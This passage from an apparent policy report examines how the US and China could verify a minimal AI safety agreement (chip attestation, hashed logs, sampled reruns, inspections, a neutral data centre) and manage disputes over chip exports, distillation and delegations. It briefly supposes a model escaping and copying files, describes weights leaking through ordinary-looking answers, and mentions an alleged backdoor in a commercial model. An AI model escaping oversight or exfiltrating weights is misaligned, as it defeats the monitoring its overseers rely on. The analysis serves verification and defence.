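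How quick this would be is disputed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham point out that readings from a chip come from hardware the operator controls, and that the tamper-resistant monitoring software they require does not exist yet. Both sides can be right, because a feature that protects a bank's data from a cloud company may not stop a government that owns the building and can take the machines apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the approach "technically feasible in principle but unevenly mature in practice".

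Harack and colleagues estimate that designing new chip features and making enough chips for them to matter would take several years, and Nvidia and Huawei might both have to cooperate. Separate monitoring devices might take only several months of concentrated work, since they are simpler and do not have to be fast AI chips.

But a signature is only as trustworthy as the company that made the key. If signed reports from Nvidia's chips showed that an American company was complying, Beijing would have to believe that Washington had not persuaded Nvidia to add a way to fake them. Washington would have the same doubt about Huawei. Neither could settle it by examining the chip, because nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to verify chip manufacturing that concluded no single technique gives enough assurance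 against a highly capable opponent. Someone could alter the chip's design, manufacturing or packaging, and the owner could not fix this with a software update.

Suspicion of this kind has obstructed safety cooperation before. Harack and colleagues recount that when the United States considered sharing technology to help secure Pakistan's nuclear weapons, Pakistan's government worried that the devices might let the Americans stop it from using its arsenal. No method available at the time could resolve that doubt. A Chinese official could reasonably have a similar worry about an American component that reports on Chinese data centres.

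The two countries could reduce the need for trust in several ways. They could make simple monitoring chips together in an older factory, where the technology is less secret and the product easier to inspect. They could also have two independently built devices calculate every hash and raise an alarm if the results differ. The work on exact reruns helps too, because an auditor who can reproduce an Nvidia chip's arithmetic on an ordinary processor doesn't have to trust Nvidia for that step. Emulating the chip may be slow, but that matters little when the auditor reruns only a few hundred answers.

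A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a trusted computer. It lets the operator prove mathematically, without revealing the weights, that the declared model produced an answer. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. At that speed, proving a single 300-token answer would take about nine days, and frontier models are far larger.

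### A shared data centre and the inspectors it needs

Until such proofs become practical, a checker has to rerun the model, which requires its weights. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both countries would build, maintain and guard. The operator's files would arrive encrypted with keys from both sides, so that neither could open them alone. Computers inside would rerun the model and release only the result of the check. The governments could also agree to wait several months before checking sensitive work, so that it reveals less about current plans.

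The obvious objection is that the models could be stolen. Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that experts did not believe any civilian AI data centre could withstand a serious attack by a capable state. A building that held the best American and Chinese models would be among the world's most attractive targets, and the two states most likely to attack it would have helped to design it. An American developer that treats its weights as its main asset would probably refuse to send them, and the US government might well forbid the transfer.

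A smaller version would keep the weights on the operator's premises. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that records hashes during normal operation and later reruns only selected parts of the calculation in a protected area of a chip. The protected hardware can therefore be modest and could sit in the operator's own building. This would reduce the problem, but both sides would still have to trust that hardware.

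*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that many of the ideal technical methods of verification are not yet feasible, but that physical inspection can often replace them. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for precedents in the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has long experience of inspecting sites whose owners have secrets.

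In the scheme that Harack and colleagues outline, inspectors would do most of their work at the start, confirming which machines the data centre contains and how they are connected. They would return when the operator replaced equipment, when the other government demanded a visit, and at random times. Between visits, seals, cameras and other sensors could detect whether anyone had opened a machine, without the sensors recording what it calculated. Inspectors could also interview staff, although interviews would be less useful if staff could lie convincingly.

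An alarm from any of these instruments would be a reason to ask questions but would not prove a violation. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry and may turn out to have an innocent cause, such as a mistake in the operator's declaration.

The trade-off between transparency and security is also most severe in inspections. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without requiring governments or companies to expose their secrets. That is plausible for the contents of a model or a conversation, which encryption can protect, but less so for the building, because an inspector who confirms that a network monitor covers every cable also learns how the site is laid out and guarded. Governments can reduce the damage in advance by keeping AI data centres away from secret military equipment, as Harack and colleagues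 recommend, and neither government needs an agreement to do so.

The table compares the methods. Where no one has published an estimate, the entries are judgements.

| Method | Readiness | Cost and time to build | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning sampled answers | Works in research tests on models of up to 30 billion weights | Little extra computing, plus a trusted place to do it | Weights and sampled conversations, to the trusted computer only |
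| Reports from chips | Some features exist, but not proof against a state that owns the machines | Mainly software for existing features; several years for new chips | Which software and model each chip has loaded |
| Network monitor | Design only | A small team for a few months for a demonstration; more for a full site | Hashes, and roughly how busy the site is |
| Power sensors | Prototype on one chip | Can be added to existing machines; no estimate for a full site | When chips do undeclared work, and patterns of use |
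| On-site inspection | Long experience in nuclear arms control | Staff and seals, but probably long negotiations | Number and type of machines, layout and security |
| Neutral data centre | Nobody has built one | A few years of serious effort | Only verdicts if it works; both countries' weights if it fails |

### Which clauses need any of this?

None of the four sample clauses depends on these instruments. Harack and colleagues rate several kinds of agreement by whether states could verify them now and after five years of serious preparation. They think states can already verify the sharing of knowledge about AI risks, within political limits, and the testing clause consists mostly of such sharing. They think states can't yet verify rules on what data centres may compute, but could after the five years. If the US and China waited for those instruments before making a minimal agreement, they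 would probably miss the period in which it would be most useful.

The main doubt about incident alerts is whether a government knew about an event, which no sensor can detect. Hashed logs could still help after an incident. If a developer had deposited hashes of its test logs with a third party before a model escaped, it could later show the victim's government that it had not altered the record of which files the model copied.

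Governments can use the same technology to check the clause on non-state actors without any foreign access. Rinberg and colleagues developed their check to let a company detect whether a compromised server was leaking the company's model weights through ordinary-looking answers. They put the check on a separate, isolated server, which the company can secure more heavily because that server does not have to answer customers quickly. Each government could include this check in its own security standard without having to see the other's results.

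Instruments at data centres will not solve the problem of verifying the clause on military decisions. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years. Weapons move, their owners want to hide where they are, and a check that works in a guarded building is much harder to carry out on a drone.

Hashes would help the testing clause most. Each test summary is already supposed to identify the version tested, and a hash would do this precisely. For an open-weight model, anyone could check the hash against the published file. This would cost almost nothing and would stop a developer from testing one model and publishing another, but it would not show that the tests took place or were done well. For a closed model, the hash would at first be an unverified claim, but the developer could not later change its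 account of which version it had tested. If the two governments ever agreed to reruns, an auditor could use the hash to confirm that the same version was being tested.

The yearly joint exercise could also try out the audit method at little risk. Both teams would use an old open-weight model, so there would be no weights to steal and no need for a neutral building. If one team used Nvidia chips and the other used Huawei's, they would also learn how much honest results differ between the two, which any later agreement would have to know. The following paragraphs could go into the testing clause:

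> 1. Each summary of safety tests will include a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights tested. It will also record whether the version released to the public or to customers has the same fingerprint and, if not, what the developer changed.
>
> 2. In the yearly joint exercise, each team will answer an agreed set of questions with the chosen open-weight model, but will secretly use another public model for some of them. The other team will rerun a random sample and try to identify the substitutions. The teams will then exchange their error rates and descriptions of the hardware and software they used.
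>
> 3. Nothing in this clause gives either government access to the other's data centres, or to weights that a developer has not published.

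## Keeping the agreement alive amid disputes over chips and trade

The four sample clauses can take effect without any instruments at data centres, so whether they last will depend mostly on politics. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department announced new limits on China's access to AI chips. According to a press release from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the American side of the AI talks, so Beijing would be relying on AI warnings negotiated by a department that helped write the chip limits.

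### The disputes over chips

The most advanced AI chip that Chinese companies can buy with an American licence is Nvidia's H200, a generation behind the company's Blackwell chips. The Next Web lists the conditions: sales to China may not exceed half of Nvidia's American sales, an American laboratory must check each shipment, buyers must certify that they will not use the chips for military purposes, and 25 percent of the revenue goes to the US government.

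So far the licences have produced few deliveries. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes congressional records of approvals from December 2025 to May 2026, with the entries marked "Approved, not shipped". By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of chips from the H200's product family in its third quarter and has since stopped shipping them.

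Bessent said after Shenzhen that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips. In May, Fudan University had blamed the American conditions on the sales. The chips must pass through the United States for testing, which makes Chinese buyers worry about tampering and hidden backdoors, and sharing the revenue could amount to accepting Washington's authority over supply-chain rules. Both explanations can be true, since a government that distrusts imported chips has more reason to favour its own industry. Chinese chips already had over 41 percent of the Chinese market in 2025.

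Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, and the November rule is meant to limit this. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will give Chinese companies more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That limit is far below the size of the sites that satellites reliably find, so enforcement will depend on what suppliers and cloud companies know about their customers. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

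The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because Washington believes smugglers divert chips from these countries to China. The rule exempts many shipments to American-owned companies. Congress is watching the controls too, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licence records in November.

China's Foreign Ministry called the new rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). It also objected to "long-arm jurisdiction", by which it meant applying American law to trade between China and other countries. According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from the two presidents' consensus and threatened countermeasures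 if Washington persisted. Xi still met Trump two days later, which suggests that a chip dispute need not stop the leaders from talking. The meeting is weaker evidence that technical staff would keep talking, because their meetings are easier to cancel quietly.

### Accusations of model copying

The two governments also disagree about distillation, which means training a model, usually a smaller one, on a stronger model's answers. In one Chinese project, researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) draws on a Reuters review of more than 300 documents to describe how the practice has spread from universities into Chinese industry. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic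 restrict it in their terms of use.

In April the State Department told its diplomats to raise Chinese companies' alleged distillation of American models with other governments, according to The East is Read's *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*. In September several American agencies publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. China's Commerce Ministry replied that distillation was a neutral technique that American companies also used, and that calling it an attack was a double standard, Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

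It is uncertain how much distillation has helped China. An American official told Reuters it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers also credited advances in engineering, algorithms and data. Distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities and still requires computing power.

The most useful exchange on distillation took place in Chengdu in July. US Commerce officials told Chinese regulators that some distillation could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese defended the technique but, according to the American official, said they were open to acting in cases of actual theft. They made no concrete commitment. An AI safety agreement should leave distillation to such talks, because a clause on criminals and terrorists would be much harder to agree on if it also covered Alibaba's training methods.

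The mistrust now affects each country's ordinary use of the other's models. In October Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, and China's Commerce Ministry opposed the order, according to China Economic Net's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Alibaba had earlier banned internal use of Anthropic's Claude after a Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in the product.

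### Should Washington trade chips for safety?

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported chip controls in 2023 but now thinks that loosening them could be a fair trade for a safety deal. In an interview with The Wire China in May, he argued that the controls had slowed China but had not stopped it from building powerful AI, and estimated that it was only six months behind. He also argued that China would see the sweeping controls as an act of aggression, and that criminals with a powerful open-weight model would threaten both countries. He would not give up the controls without getting something in return.

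Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, looks at a similar gap and reaches the opposite conclusion, that Washington should tighten chip controls and keep them out of the dialogue altogether. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he writes that China is eight months behind and that tighter controls could increase that to 18 or 24 months, because China will make only about 2 percent as much AI computing power this year as American companies. He thinks Beijing might then accept limits to restrain American models that it feared.

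Several authors who are friendlier to cooperation also reject trading chips for safety commitments. Singer wants narrow talks on extreme risks but thinks Washington should refuse "chips for safety" in 2026, as it did in 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander want experts from the two countries to talk, with no concessions by either side. All three disagree with McGuire about how much China already cares about safety.

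Pressure on China can also make cooperation harder. Anthropic favours tighter controls because it expects developers in both countries to rush their releases if China catches up. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* quotes the industry analyst Paul Triolo's reply that publicly attributing Chinese progress to theft and loopholes will make technical talks harder. McGuire's plan also depends on a wider gap making Beijing more cooperative, but the gap might just as easily lead Beijing to put all its effort into catching up.

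Offering China chips in exchange for a minimal agreement looks like a mistake. The sample clauses on alerts and testing are useful to both governments, so giving chips in return would imply that China was doing the United States a favour. Beijing might then stop sending alerts whenever a chip shipment was late. The H200 chips on offer are also a weak incentive while Chinese companies order so few of them. Washington would have to offer something better, such as Blackwell chips, which it could not take back if China broke its promise.

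But Mallaby has a much larger deal in mind, in which both governments would review models before release and stop developers from publishing the weights of powerful ones. China would have to give up far more for that than for an incident channel, so Beijing would expect something substantial in return. Negotiators could reasonably discuss chips as part of that larger deal, but not as part of the minimal agreement.

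Keeping the subjects apart will still be difficult because Washington has mixed them before. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* recounts that the Trump administration presented its 2025 decision to allow sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, as a bargaining tool with China. Rhodium Group also saw the decision as a response to Chinese pressure, including over licences for critical raw materials, so Chinese negotiators have good reason to think export controls are negotiable. Fudan University calls chips the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity in the AI talks.

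### The trade truce and the calendar

The tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi will probably decide whether to extend it when they meet in Miami in mid-December. A new bilateral Board of Trade, which is working on the planned tariff cuts, first met by video on 13 November, Ng reports. If the truce lapses, Bessent and He Lifeng will have to manage a trade conflict and the AI talks at the same time. The licence deadline for data centres comes about five weeks after the truce's expiry date.

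Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, suggests in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two governments avoid new sanctions or technology limits immediately before a dialogue. Xiao finds contradictions on both sides. Washington wants to discuss shared risks while treating China's AI as a threat, and Beijing asks for substantive technical talks without publishing an agenda of its own.

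Washington would find it hard to promise never to announce chip rules in the month before a session, because Beijing could then delay the rules by asking for more sessions. Telling Beijing about a rule in advance would give companies time to stockpile chips. A simpler solution is to set the session dates a year ahead and hold the sessions regardless of what either government has just announced. The trade ministries can argue about chips in separate meetings that same week.

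### Who knows about the models, and who can decide

Even if the leaders keep supporting the dialogue, their officials may not be able to carry it out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, meaning that the people who know how to test frontier models are usually not the people who make policy. The September agreement fits this description, since the two presidents promised an incident channel but named no agency to run it.

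| Role | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | CAISI; the Energy Department for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory and some other members of CnAISDA |
| Controlling releases | No agency has clear authority | CAC, through registration and security assessments |
| Cyber and intelligence work | National Security Agency and others | Ministries of state security and public security |
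| Diplomacy | State Department | Foreign Ministry |
| Access to the president | Bessent; the National Security Council | Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff; He Lifeng on trade |

CAISI has more experience testing frontier models than any other American agency, but little political protection. In April, the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days because of a previous job at Anthropic. Officials reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing evaluations for a time, though it released two assessments of Chinese models in July. The Energy Department has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since 2024. The Treasury has the president's confidence, but only a small staff and little background in AI.

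China's Foreign Ministry speaks for the country abroad but can't give orders to the CAC, the security services or the army. The Commerce Ministry has more power because it controls exports, but higher bodies can overrule it. The CAC is better placed because it answers to a party commission on which Cai Qi sits. Asia Society therefore expects the CAC's warnings about AI to reach top leaders quickly. But the CAC has worked mainly on online content, and China has no single public body that does CAISI's job.

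A delegation could be quite small and still have both knowledge and authority. The American delegation could include a senior Treasury official, a tester from CAISI, someone from the National Security Council and a diplomat. The Chinese delegation could include an official from He Lifeng's office, a tester from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a CAC official and a diplomat. An Energy Department specialist could join for sessions on nuclear or biological risks. The National Security Agency has much of the relevant expertise, but Asia Society doubts that a spy agency should attend the first sessions. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence would also be an awkward choice because it is on an American export blacklist.

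The members should stay the same from one session to the next. Asia Society points out that American officials change with each administration, and the Geneva talks did not survive the last change. Keeping the same members would not stop Beijing from leaving hotlines unanswered for political reasons, as it has before, but when the leaders do want to cooperate, they will need people who can understand the test results.

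### Choosing a legal form

| Form | Speed | Legal force | Role of Congress | Exit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel statements | Days | None | No vote | Either side can ignore its own text | AI passages of September 2026 |
| Joint statement | Days to weeks | Usually none | No vote | Easy, but means disowning a shared text | Three-way nuclear declaration of November 2026 |
| Memorandum | Weeks to months | Depends on the wording; often none | No vote, though Congress may receive the text | By notice, if the text requires it | US–China rules for military encounters, 2014 |
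| Treaty | Many months or years | Binding | Two-thirds of the senators voting must approve | By formal notice | New START |

Parallel statements are the fastest option because neither government has to accept the other's wording, but this also means the two texts can differ. Even the few lines from September, as quoted by ChinaTechNews, use different names for the technology. Such differences would be dangerous in a clause that gives an official two hours to send an alert.

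A treaty would take too long and probably fail. It would need support from both parties. The Democrats won control of Congress in November, and their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, had already called selling H200s to China dangerous. Jack Goldsmith, the Harvard law professor who had doubted the 2015 hacking pledge, raised a more basic problem in a debate with Mallaby. A treaty would struggle to define what it forbids, because AI's harmful and harmless uses overlap so much, whereas a nuclear weapon is easy to tell from a civilian reactor. A treaty also might not be much harder to leave than a less formal agreement, because American presidents have withdrawn from arms treaties without asking the Senate.

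A non-binding memorandum, with one text in two languages, suits the sample clauses best. Making it binding would add little, because no court would enforce a promise to answer an alert, and government lawyers would probably take longer to approve the text. A US president could still make a binding agreement without a Senate vote, as the United States did with the Soviet Union in 1972 and 1988. Asia Society expects the talks to produce several small arrangements over one or two years rather than a single treaty.

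Congress would still have some influence. It pays for the staff who would run an American contact desk, and it would have to pass any federal law requiring developers to report accidents. In China, the CAC could probably impose the same requirement by regulation.

### The companies, which own the models but sign nothing

OpenAI or DeepSeek would know about an escaped agent before either government did, yet neither company would be a party to the agreement. Singer wants American officials to work closely with developers before and during the talks. Developers know their models best and can warn a delegation when an answer would give away trade secrets. Singer also advises officials to keep in mind that developers have their own interests. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls and Nvidia wants to sell chips, so companies in the talks could bring back the chip dispute that the delegations are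 trying to keep out.

Companies should therefore advise the delegations without joining them. Each company could promise its own government in writing to report incidents and follow the testing procedures, and the two governments could exchange lists of the companies that had. If a company was missing from a list, the other government would at least know that the agreement had a gap there.

Washington could use its export control powers to make developers cooperate with the agreement, which would be stronger than relying on voluntary undertakings. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that Washington already uses export controls as a de facto licensing system to decide who may use American models. But using them to enforce the agreement would make an AI safety rule look like one more export control, which is how many people in Beijing already see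 it.

### Do talks give away know-how or buy time?

McGuire thinks Beijing sees AI safety talks as a way to get technology that will help it catch up. But the sample clause on testing lets each side withhold its most sensitive techniques, and Chinese developers probably learn far more by querying American models directly than they would from the talks.

Talks could also give China more time if Washington postponed other measures to protect the talks. This has not happened so far in the AI talks, since the November rule came out three days before a summit. The worry is still reasonable, because the 2025 decision on the H20 shows that Washington sometimes relaxes controls for the sake of the wider relationship. The best protection is to state in the agreement that neither government owes the other any restraint on chips while talks continue.

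Despite these risks, some former officials expect talks to provide useful insight. Jeannette Chu, who was the senior export-control official at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argued in remarks reported by Chow that refusing to talk would make it harder to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them. But if Chinese officials decide that the Americans have come to look for weaknesses, they will send people who know very little, and the US will not learn much from them. Both sides would get more from the talks if each expected to be observed and prepared its answers accordingly.

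On balance, the talks are worth the risk if technical staff agree beforehand on what they may discuss. The talks will probably yield only modest insight, but a CAISI tester who has met the person running tests in Shanghai will find it easier to judge whether a strange result from there is a mistake, a bluff or a warning.

### Sample wording

The following text could introduce a memorandum that contains the earlier clauses.

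The memorandum would be a political commitment that creates no legal obligations, and its English and Chinese texts would have equal status. Each clause would be a separate annex, and either government could leave an annex with six months' written notice while the others continued. The memorandum would not cover export controls, tariffs, sanctions or the use of one model's outputs to train another. Neither government would suspend its commitments because of a dispute on those subjects, or expect concessions on them in return for keeping its commitments. The delegations would meet twice a year on dates fixed a year in advance. If a session could not take place, their technical members would meet by video within 30 days. Each delegation would include an official who reports to the national leadership, a specialist who tests frontier models, an official responsible for domestic regulation or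 security, and a diplomat. Each government would try to keep the same members for at least two years. Before every session, each government would consult its developers and give the other a list of those that have agreed in writing to follow the relevant annexes. Developers would not take part in negotiations.
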